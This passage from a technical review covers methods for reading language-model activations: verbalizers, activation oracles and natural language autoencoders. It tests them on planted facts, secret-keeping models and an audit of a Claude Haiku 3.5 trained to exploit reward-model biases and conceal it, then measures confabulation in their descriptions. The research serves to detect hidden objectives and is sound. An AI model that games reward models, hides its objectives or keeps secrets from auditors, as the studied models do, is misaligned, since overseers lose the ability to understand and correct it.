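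A verbalizer could also recover the text from the activations and then answer as the control does, a shortcut called text inversion. To test whether this was feasible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its activations at layer 15. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. With activations from every token, its average accuracy was again 0.64. With a single activation, the reconstructions were poorer and accuracy was about 0.3 at best. Patchscopes, likewise limited to reading from one layer and writing to one, scored about 0.1. So the activations hold enough of the text for inversion to explain the trained verbalizer's whole score, although the experiment doesn't show that the verbalizer works this way.

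### Invented people

Li and colleagues created PersonaQA to ask questions that the text could not answer. It is a set of invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained target models on biographies and interviews of these people, then asked verbalizers about the people.

The original version follows stereotypes, so an Ahmed Hassan might come from Egypt and like koshari. The shuffled version keeps the names but redistributes the attributes at random, so Ahmed Hassan might now be an Italian who likes jollof rice. The fantasy version uses made-up names and attributes. The table shows average accuracy over the six attributes for models based on Llama.

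| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained verbalizer's accuracy on countries fell from 0.72 in the original version to 0.03 in the shuffled one. Its success had depended on names that suggest a country. Patchscopes kept some accuracy after shuffling, but mostly on sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers and it gets many attempts. When a verbalizer read activations from a target model trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the old stereotypes better than the facts the target model had learned. Li and colleagues had checked that the target model knew the fantasy facts, so the zeros were not caused by a failure to plant them.

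They then also trained the verbalizer on invented people, using a larger fantasy set with at most ten possible values for each attribute. Average accuracy rose to 0.24 for the trained verbalizer and 0.35 for Patchscopes, compared with 0.25 for a linear probe. But accuracy was no lower, at 0.27 and 0.37, when the same kind of verbalizer read activations from an ordinary Llama that had never been trained on these people. Luck accounts for some of these scores because there were so few possible values. The verbalizers were probably reading the names from the activations and supplying the rest themselves.

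A verbalizer from a different model family would at least have different knowledge. But in Li and colleagues' tests, a Ministral verbalizer trained to read Llama's activations scored only between 0 and 0.20 on the six kinds of question in the earlier benchmark. Llama scored between 0.41 and 0.84 on the same kinds of question when reading its own activations.

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people and tried it on activation oracles, which have much broader training but had never encountered the planted facts. For the open models, the oracles answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained copy. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 per cent correctly, although the additional training data made no clear difference in its case. Most answers were still wrong, but an oracle cannot infer a shuffled fact from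 the person's name or its own knowledge, so the improvement on the open models is reasonable evidence that the oracles recovered some of the planted knowledge from the models' internal states.

The target models were also inconsistent in answering questions about these facts. They answered more than 80 per cent of open questions correctly ("What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?") but only about 55 per cent of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, where guessing would score 50. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. If so, even a perfect translator would have scored well below 100 per cent, though the highest achievable score is unknown.

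### Secret words

A secret is a harder test than a fact, because the target model has learned not to reveal it. Karvonen and colleagues used three kinds of secret-keeping model built by Cywiński and colleagues:

- Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B play the party game Taboo. Each gives clues to a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", and never says it.
- Another set treats every user as belonging to one gender but denies knowing the user's gender.
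- A version of Llama-3.3-70B follows instructions written in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and does not disclose them. This secret is in the input, but in a form that the model has to decode.

The researchers asked each model for its secret, received a harmless reply, and then asked the oracle a direct question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle named 21 per cent of the secret words, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier technique for reading a model's internals. For the hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier technique 52 per cent. On two of the three tasks, the oracle also outperformed the strongest method without access to internals, which was to have the model complete a user message that began with words like "The secret is".

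These scores benefited from some choices that an auditor of an unknown model couldn't make as well. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. For the secret words, activations from the single token that opens the assistant's reply worked better than those from the whole prompt, but for the other secrets the whole prompt did better. Activations from halfway through the target model also worked better than those from three quarters of the way through.

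Bazzani and Mossing found a similar dependence in natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Their baseline NLA learned to describe layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for six of the 20 secret words, including "snow" and "ship", it revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. A version that reads 28 layers at once did better on those six. Averaging activations over long windows made the NLA's descriptions less likely to reveal the secret word, because they mention it far more often at the start of the reply than elsewhere.

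Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles did worse when trained on the secret-keeping model itself, though one might expect them to do better. They taught versions of Qwen3-8B one of five secret words each and trained oracles on activations from different versions. For the models that gave clues willingly and had been trained only on the game, the oracles named the exact word with the following accuracy:

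| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

Some of the activations came from replies that contained clues, and anyone who recovered a good clue might guess "moon". Clues can't explain all of the 94 per cent, because the first oracle also did well when the reply was fixed, uninformative text. It did less well with models that had learned to refuse outright.

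In the oracles that missed the secret word, a linear probe on a late layer could still identify it far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the oracle's trained weights in layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right answer rose again. Given a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but could find "moon", while an oracle trained on the "moon" model tended to miss "moon" but could find "leaf".

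A plausible reason is that traces of the secret were present throughout the oracle's training, but none of the training questions depended on them, so the oracle may have learned to ignore them. Training an oracle on a suspect model therefore risks teaching it to ignore what the investigator is looking for, if that is always present.

### Traits acquired in fine-tuning

Asking the oracle for "the secret word" reveals that there is one. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this hint in another test, which used six models they had fine-tuned to give bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports. Half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, to make the change less conspicuous.

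The researchers asked each model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted the original model's activations on the first ten tokens from the fine-tuned model's. They gave the oracle this difference and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An agent built on GPT-5 then read ten of the oracle's answers, and it could also question both versions of the model before writing its guess at what the fine-tuning was about.

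The agent's hypotheses averaged 2 points out of 5, the score for naming the right subject, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was bad. An earlier technique that needs tuning for every model scored the same, and both did slightly better than an agent that could only talk to the models. A higher score may not have been possible, since only one of the six models behaved badly on unrelated topics. The oracle still found a trace of the planted subject in a request for a joke, although the text of the request gave no hint of it.

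### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In the most ambitious test of this kind, an auditor tries to find out why a model behaves oddly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit reward models, the models that score an assistant's answers during training. Those researchers first trained it on synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

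The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the target model and use whichever tools the researchers gave it: an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or a search of the training data. An audit succeeded only if the agent's report established that the target model knew about the preferences as a documented phenomenon; a list of strange habits was not enough. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

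According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Most audits therefore failed even with an NLA.

The results changed when agents could search the training data. Agents with only the first-stage data did well without an NLA, because they would search for "reward model" and find the Oxford documents almost at once. The NLA did not help them and may have distracted them. Agents with all the data did worse, because they expected the cause to lie in the second stage and mostly searched there, but the NLA did raise their win rate.

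Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the synthetic documents and failed with one trained on a corpus without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their tools on general text without the documents, so neither could be used to search for them indirectly.

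The NLA began as a copy of the target model, so its own weights already contained information about the Oxford study, and it may have drawn on those instead of the activations. Li and colleagues' reverse experiment showed that a verbalizer can report information from its own weights when the activation contains none of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA result as training drawing out the target model's latent knowledge. That may be enough for an auditor, because any knowledge in the verbalizer's starting weights is also the target model's. It does not show that the target model was representing the study while it wrote the recipe. One way to check would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 and see whether its descriptions still mention reward models.

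Success also depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where previous research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through, the depth used for the paper's general evaluations, often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor without the earlier research might easily have chosen the later layer.

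The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, but it helped them connect a habit they had already noticed with the reason behind it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought that an earlier grading scheme gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a rule to correct this. They tuned the scheme until it agreed with their own grades on 22 reports, then left it unchanged for all the audits. The rule is reasonable given what the agents had to show, but it would tend to favour the NLA, which produces such evidence in plain English.

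### Using oracles on new tasks

Researchers who have tried activation oracles on their own problems tend to be less enthusiastic than these benchmarks suggest. *Building better activation oracles* collects complaints that the answers contain invented details, that they are often too vague to be wrong, and that text inversion makes it hard to tell whether a good answer came from anything except the nearby words. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles never learned to express uncertainty, so the oracles usually answer whether or not they have good grounds.

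The wording of the question can change the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings moved scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. One replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. A leading question can also lead the oracle to make up a false explanation. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. To limit such effects, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks its question in both orders ("in evaluation or in deployment" and the reverse) and averages the results, in case the oracle favours the last option.

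Some apparent failures have come from the scoring. Earlier testers found that oracles were close to chance at detecting sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. The oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "no" to almost any yes-or-no question, which gives an accuracy of 0.50 when half the cases are sycophantic. *Building better activation oracles* instead measured how strongly the oracle leaned towards "yes" in each case. When a sycophantic case was paired with one that wasn't, the sycophantic case got the higher value 83 per cent of the time. The oracle's output therefore contained information about sycophancy that a user who read only its answers would have missed.

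The same team built AObench, a set of 11 tests for oracles. Two of them, naming the secret word and identifying a persona, come from the work on planted knowledge. In others, the oracle has to predict a number in a calculation, say which answer a model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, or notice that a problem lacks necessary information. One test checks directly for text inversion by comparing whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully when the activations come from identical words in different contexts. An oracle that only recovers the words would give the same answer each time.

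The original recipe for activation oracles scored 0.244 on AObench, where 0 is chance, and the improved recipe scored 0.435. New training questions produced the largest single gain, raising the score to 0.310. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so answers are still often vague. The team concludes that oracles still hallucinate frequently, and that in many settings a person could learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

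The oracle does better when it receives more activations. In one test, it had to explain why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning. The original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. It needed about 20 to match a copy of Qwen3-8B that read the text. Comparing them with many activations is fairer than with one, but the oracle's advantage over plain reading was still small. The team once trained a model on the same task with text in place of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison early in the project and don't regard it as strong evidence, but this control would matter most to anyone who wants to use oracles as monitors.

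Repeating the question is a simple way to filter out wrong answers. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When the team asked ten times and kept only the cases where at least eight answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases remained. In an audit with 1,000 questions, that would leave 194 answers, of which about 183 would be correct. The filter does not remove systematic errors, such as those of an oracle that always guesses Egypt for Ahmed Hassan.

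### Knowledge that nobody planted

Knowledge that researchers plant in a model may be easier to find than what the model learns in ordinary training. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave an unusually clear trace in the activations, even on unrelated text. Several of the experiments diluted the planted material with ordinary conversations for this reason, but dilution may not remove the trace. Bersia and Gaintseva mixed in equal parts of ordinary data for half of their models, and linear probes on the activations from unrelated requests could still identify which secret a model had learned with nearly perfect accuracy. A translator may be detecting this trace, which a belief acquired gradually from millions of documents might not leave.

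Planted knowledge could also be harder to read than natural knowledge. The PersonaQA models could state their facts in one format but not in another, a limitation that hardly applies to natural knowledge such as facts about Paris. The scores may therefore be too high or too low, and the 21 per cent success rate for secret words can't be used to estimate the success rate for anything else. Researchers running these tests also know what to look for, whereas someone investigating a released model has to decide which questions to ask. A test in which every model has a secret can't measure how often the oracle would name a secret for a model that doesn't have one.

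Bazzani and Mossing tried to avoid planting altogether. They looked for things that Qwen3-8B probably learned to recognise because they help it predict text, but which it is bad at stating when asked. They settled on three:

- the age group of a blog's author, from 901 posts and three groups
- the period in which a book was written, from 996 excerpts and three periods between 1700 and 1920
- the native language of someone writing in English, from 849 essays and nine languages.

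After documents that gave the answer away were removed, Qwen3-8B had to name the attribute, either from the document itself or from NLA descriptions of activations at four to eight places in it. The question was asked in 32 wordings, because any single one might happen to suit one condition. For nearly all the wordings, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

This reverses Li and colleagues' first result, where the text alone was as good as the activations. It suggests that the descriptions contained information the model could not get from the text by answering directly. But that information may not have come from the target model's activations. The NLA's warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, and these may have taught the verbalizer to draw conclusions about a writer that Qwen3-8B would not have drawn. A useful control would be a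 copy of Qwen3-8B trained to write the same sort of summary from the text alone.

The advantage also depends on the target model. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so these questions would reveal little about what Opus knows but can't say. Training the NLA for longer did not always help. Accuracy on the period of a book rose early in training and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. Recovery of planted secret words improved for most of the run, so a developer who used them to decide when to stop training could end up with a tool that is worse at finding natural knowledge. On a different natural question, whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's answer, Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which NLAs and other techniques added nothing to what could be learned from the transcript.

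Li and colleagues suggest a way to keep the control that planting provides without fine-tuning anything. A newer model's training data can include events that happened after an older model's training ended, so the older model could serve as the verbalizer and the newer one as the target. If the verbalizer correctly reported such an event from the target's activations, and the input text didn't mention it, the knowledge would have to come from the target, which would have learned it in ordinary training. However, this test requires the verbalizer and target to be different models, and Li and colleagues' own attempt to read Llama's activations with Ministral mostly failed.

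## Checking descriptions against the source text

Planted facts test a translator on a few items that a researcher chose in advance. Researchers can check much more against the text that the target model was reading, because they always have that text and free-form descriptions contain many claims about it.

### Marking each claim

The judge is usually another language model. It reads the text up to the position of the activation, splits the description into separate claims and marks each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. A claim is unsupported if the text neither implies it nor rules it out. Judging the description as a whole works less well because a single error can go unnoticed among correct statements, as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out.

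Zhao and colleagues use the example of a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted on March 9, 2002. A verbalizer might describe the activation as "a directors' awards ceremony in Los Angeles in March 2003, hosted by Carl Reiner".

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The text is about a directors' awards ceremony | Supported |
| Carl Reiner hosted it | Supported |
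| It took place in March 2003 | Contradicted |
| It took place in Los Angeles | Unsupported |

Half the claims lack support, but only a quarter contradict the text. If the judge treats the month and the year as separate claims, these rates fall to 40 and 20 per cent. Under the judge's instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a detail is not a hallucination just because the reference text omits it, so "Los Angeles" would be an error only if the ceremony took place somewhere else. Rates from studies with different rules are therefore hard to compare.

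The judge can also make mistakes. A language model that restates claims before checking them may silently correct them, so *Decomposed Entailment* has it copy them word for word. The judge may also overlook the passage that supports a claim. Lek and colleagues require an exact quotation from the text for every "supported" or "contradicted" verdict, which makes those verdicts easy to verify. An "unsupported" verdict has no quotation to check, so overlooked passages inflate the rate of unsupported claims. Scoring by shared words can instead give too much credit. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) warns that an answer can score well for mentioning the right names even if what it says about them is false.

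Vague descriptions also pass this check, so a low error rate means little without a measure of how much the descriptions convey.

### Right theme, wrong details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied this method to the natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Claude Opus 4.6, using ordinary documents as the source texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims, judged them and sorted them by specificity into themes, entities and details. For a passage on Korean history, a theme claim might be that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, an entity claim that it mentions a figure named Jungjong, and a detail claim that it contains a particular quotation. According to figures cited by Zhang and Turner, the source texts supported 64 per cent of theme claims, 28 per cent of entity claims and 24 per cent of detail claims. The Haiku judge was generally reliable but put some claims in the wrong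 category.

Most false claims were still related to the subject of the text. For example, one description of the Korean passage named a historical chronicle that the passage didn't mention. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev describes the same tendency in a translator for Qwen3-8B. Given a text in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the translator kept the structure of the event but replaced the people and objects, so the description has Sarah giving away marbles.

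A verbalizer trained to answer questions had similar results. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, two judges who could see the source text rated 50 answers for each kind of question. On questions about facts, 64 to 70 per cent of answers got the topic at least partly right, but only 24 to 30 per cent got the details at least partly right. When the question was more general and asked for the gist of a text, only 8 to 16 per cent of answers were even partly on topic.

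Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across descriptions of nearby tokens. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim from the final description also appeared in the earlier ones. The result makes sense if the verbalizer invents new details each time, as it did when it gave the singer Jonn Hart three different real names. But neighbouring activations are similar, so the ten descriptions are not independent, and an error with a lasting cause will recur too. The check also requires ten descriptions instead of one.

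Reconstruction error is a weaker guide to whether a claim is true. Deleting true claims from a description increased the error more than deleting false ones did, but the effect was too noisy to judge individual claims. Denamganaï found that a true account got a better reconstruction-based score than a fluent alternative with one, two or four false claims in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons.

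### Separate judges for usefulness, support and writing

An inaccurate description may still be useful, so Lek and colleagues measure usefulness, support and writing quality separately. One language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, does all the judging, but it receives only the material required for each task.

To measure usefulness, the judge reads the description without the source text and answers multiple-choice questions. Twelve sets of questions cover properties of the source, such as its topic, sentiment or tense. In another test, the judge picks the text's true next 32 tokens from ten candidates. It also predicts whether the target model answered a user, refused or asked for clarification.

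The judge measures support by comparing the description with the source text. Lek and colleagues report the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, and the share of the description's tokens that those claims occupy. The judge measures writing quality by reading only the description and counting defects such as unfinished sentences, repetition and internal contradictions. The description of Jonn Hart fails both checks because its invented names contradict the source and one another.

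Lek and colleagues applied these measures to the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The figures are percentages.

| Target model | Properties of the text identified | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
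| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

These descriptions are useful even though more than three quarters of their claims fail the check. A judge can tell that a film review is negative from a description that gets the film's title, director and year wrong. The theme alone may also be enough to pick out the right continuation if the other nine come from texts on different subjects.

A harder test used 658 pairs of similar texts. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have nearly the same theme and vocabulary, but they give opposite answers to the question of who lent the book. For each text, Lek and colleagues calculated

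$$\log \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{own}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{other}})}$$

where $y$ is the right answer, $z_{\text{own}}$ is the description of that text and $z_{\text{other}}$ is the description of its near-twin. A description that says only that somebody lent a book scores zero. In NLAs that the researchers trained themselves, the average rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 after the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred updates.

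Most of this increase came from the denominator. As training went on, the twin's description misled the judge more, as one would expect if descriptions became more specific. The benefit from a text's own description was smaller. The probability the judge typically gave to the right answer rose from 60–67 per cent to 68–82 per cent, where guessing gives 50. So the descriptions came to carry more information about the particular text, though most of their claims about it were still unsupported.

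### Why two studies disagree about training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. They took this as a sign that training probably does not directly reward confabulation. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) correlated with their confabulation index at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90.

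Part of the disagreement comes from the index, which also includes writing defects:

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

$R$ is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, $D$ is the number of writing defects per description, and time 0 is the end of the warm start. If $R$ rises from 70 to 80 per cent and $D$ doubles, the index rises from 1 to 1.57, mostly because of worse writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined. But in Lek and colleagues' runs, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the share of tokens in such claims rose too, by up to 11 percentage points.

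Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they measure the trend by the rate of verifiably false claims, while Lek and colleagues also count claims that the text merely fails to support. If training mainly adds details that the text can neither confirm nor refute, the first measure may stay flat while the second rises. A shift from themes to details could have a similar effect, even if the verbalizer became no worse at either. With support rates of 64 per cent for themes and 24 per cent for details, 44 per cent of claims are supported in an even mix, but only 34 per cent in a mix with one theme for every three details.

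The models may also matter. The flat trend comes from Claude models, with a warm start written by Claude Opus 4.5. Lek and colleagues used much smaller models and a warm start written by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Zhang and Turner also used a small model, but with a warm start written by Claude, and saw support fall during training. Nobody has applied the same judge to both groups of NLAs throughout training, so the cause is unsettled. Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful in either study.

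### Starting from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested how far an NLA's descriptions depend on Claude's guesses in the warm start. They used Anthropic's released code and Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000. Their ordinary NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below Anthropic's 0.75.

In the first experiment, every guess ended with an added sentence: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions this way. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 of its 780 iterations. A description may contain at most 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about the activation. The verbalizer gets more reward by using that space for words that vary with the activation.

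Zhang and Turner then tried to make the addition harder to remove. They told Claude to work a love of Carthage into each guess. In one case, it compared the completion of a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 iterations, 9 per cent of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 only 0.6 per cent did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, neither with any affection, and one of them was referring to Carthage College.

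Training removed the references to Carthage because they were useless for reconstruction, whether or not they were true. The third experiment used false statements that could be useful. Claude had to identify the important features of a passage and then write something related but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. It still nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly.

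False descriptions were a poor starting point for the reconstructor. Its FVE when reading Claude's false descriptions was 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning then closed almost the whole gap:

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

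"Plausible" here means true of the text. Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to be lenient, scored each claim from 0 to 1 and skipped claims it could not judge. The result confirms that an NLA can reconstruct activations well from descriptions that are almost entirely false. A truthful start may also not be enough, because most of the initial truthfulness disappeared during training.

Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. First, a few true statements may carry most of the information. The last paragraph of a typical description deals with the final token, which even the false descriptions quoted correctly. Earlier work found that removing this paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two had little effect. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA on the last paragraph alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations.

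The second explanation is that the false claims themselves may carry information. If Claude invents different falsehoods for different kinds of text, the reconstructor can learn the pattern. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* provides more direct evidence, from an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B with an FVE of 0.413. About 90 per cent of its names, numbers and quotations had no support in the source, yet replacing them with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and styles lowered it by 0.072. This is compatible with the finding that deleting a true claim usually does more harm than deleting a false one, because a false name may matter less than a true one but these descriptions contain many more false names.

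A quick follow-up to the Carthage experiments trained the verbalizer to repeat the last 64 tokens of the text. It did this badly, and the FVE after the warm start was only 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.67, the same as an ordinary NLA trained alongside it. For a text about paleo recipes, the finished verbalizer wrote new prose about paleo cookbooks that ended with the correct final token, "macaron". Descriptions in quite different styles can therefore receive about the same reward.

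### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce confabulation with Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor uses the description to remove noise from a copy of the activation. The software mixes in random noise at many levels, from almost none to almost nothing else, and the reward adds up the reconstructor's errors in estimating that noise:

$$R(h,z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda, \lambda, z) \rVert^2 \, d\lambda$$

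Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description, $\epsilon$ the noise, $\hat\epsilon$ the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, $x_\lambda$ the mixture, and $\lambda$ the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. About 96 per cent of the variation used to rank competing descriptions came from the middle noise levels, with $\lambda$ between −4 and 4. An almost clean mixture reveals the activation without any description, and with pure noise the task is the same as in ordinary training.

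The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary NLAs trained by the same researchers.

| Target model | Method | Properties of the text identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
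| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA lowered the share of failed claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points, but 61 to 73 per cent of claims still failed. There was little loss of usefulness, though predictions of the target model's response got worse for Qwen and Apertus and better for Gemma. The new reward mostly prevents the rise in confabulation that ordinary training causes, and does little to reduce the confabulation already present after the warm start.

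The new reward may not account for the whole improvement. Anthropic's recipe scores descriptions with the current reconstructor, while Flow-NLA uses a running average of recent ones, which makes the reward steadier. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how they ran the models also limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

### Rewarding true claims

A more direct remedy is to pay the verbalizer for being right. Bazzani and Mossing did this for the last 50 iterations of their improved NLA, after 500 ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 read the text up to the activation, four continuations sampled from it and a group of descriptions. It scored each description from 1 to 9. Claims about the text had to match the text, and claims about what would come next had to match the continuations. Specific and correct claims earned the most, errors cost heavily, and claims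 that the judge could not check, such as those about the model's inner state, counted for nothing either way. For a score $s$, the training added

$$\beta\,\frac{s - 5}{4}, \qquad \beta = 0.0213$$

to the reconstruction reward. The researchers chose $\beta$ so that the judge's scores would account for about half the variation in the total reward.

Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. Opus 4.8 also measured this improvement, so some of it may reflect how that model judges claims. On most of the other tests, the extra training did no meaningful harm.

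The phase was short because when Bazzani and Mossing had earlier used such a reward throughout training, false claims became rarer but the descriptions became vague. For example, one source text announced a Korean Language Program event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward throughout called it an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting", which is accurate but would fit many other announcements. The short phase increased vagueness only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale.

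Such a reward can favour vagueness. Suppose a correct name earns one point and a wrong name loses one. A verbalizer whose names are right 28 per cent of the time then loses an average of 0.44 points for each name it gives. It scores higher by leaving names out until it can get more than half of them right. More points for correct names would lower that threshold but also encourage guessing.

*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* uses a simpler check that needs no judge. A program finds the names and numbers in a description and calculates what share of them appears in the source text. A description of the Directors Guild sentence that mentions "Carl Reiner" and "2003" would score 0.5. Over 800 training steps, the average score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, and the FVE stayed at about 0.42. However, the program only matches strings, so "Carl Reiner won the award" would pass whether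 or not the text says he won. A verbalizer can also raise its score by copying phrases from the text.

The preference training used by Zhao and colleagues also rewards matching names and numbers. They tested the trained system on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text not in the training data. It invented a patient's name in 10 per cent of cases, compared with 87 to 99 per cent for verbalizers trained to answer questions. It gave the correct name in only 3 per cent of cases, so it had mostly learned to leave names out. Its output also lost some information. A reader could tell the patient's sex from the output 96 per cent of the time before preference training but only 70 per cent afterwards, which is no better than without the output.

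### What the source text cannot settle

A claim that the text does not support may still be true of the activation, as was probably the case when descriptions called an English-speaking user Russian. Lek and colleagues did not use the source text to supervise Flow-NLA because doing so could bias descriptions away from what the activations contain. Bazzani and Mossing's results give some reason for this concern. After their factuality training, the only ability that clearly declined was noticing concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, which were absent from the text.

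A false claim in a description doesn't show that the state lacked the correct information. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =" and had the translator describe the activation just before the answer. The translator mostly produced numbers like 5, 10 and 12, whatever the problem. But on problems of medium difficulty, a linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit of the answer every time, so the activations contained information that the translator failed to extract.

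Conversely, a claim that the source text supports may only repeat that text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested this with pairs of problems, one complete and one with necessary information missing. The target model's reasoning about both contained identical neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", and the researchers gave an activation oracle the activations from those phrases. The target model's state should have differed depending on whether the problem could be solved, but the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. Its answers seem to have followed the words, and a check against the source text would not have exposed this, because any accurate statement about those words would pass.

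## Experiments that alter the state or the description

A claim can match the source text without any connection to the activation. To test for a connection, researchers alter one claim in a description and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes, or they turn the altered description into a vector and see whether that vector changes what the target model does. They also alter the activation and check whether the report changes.

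### Falsifying one claim at a time

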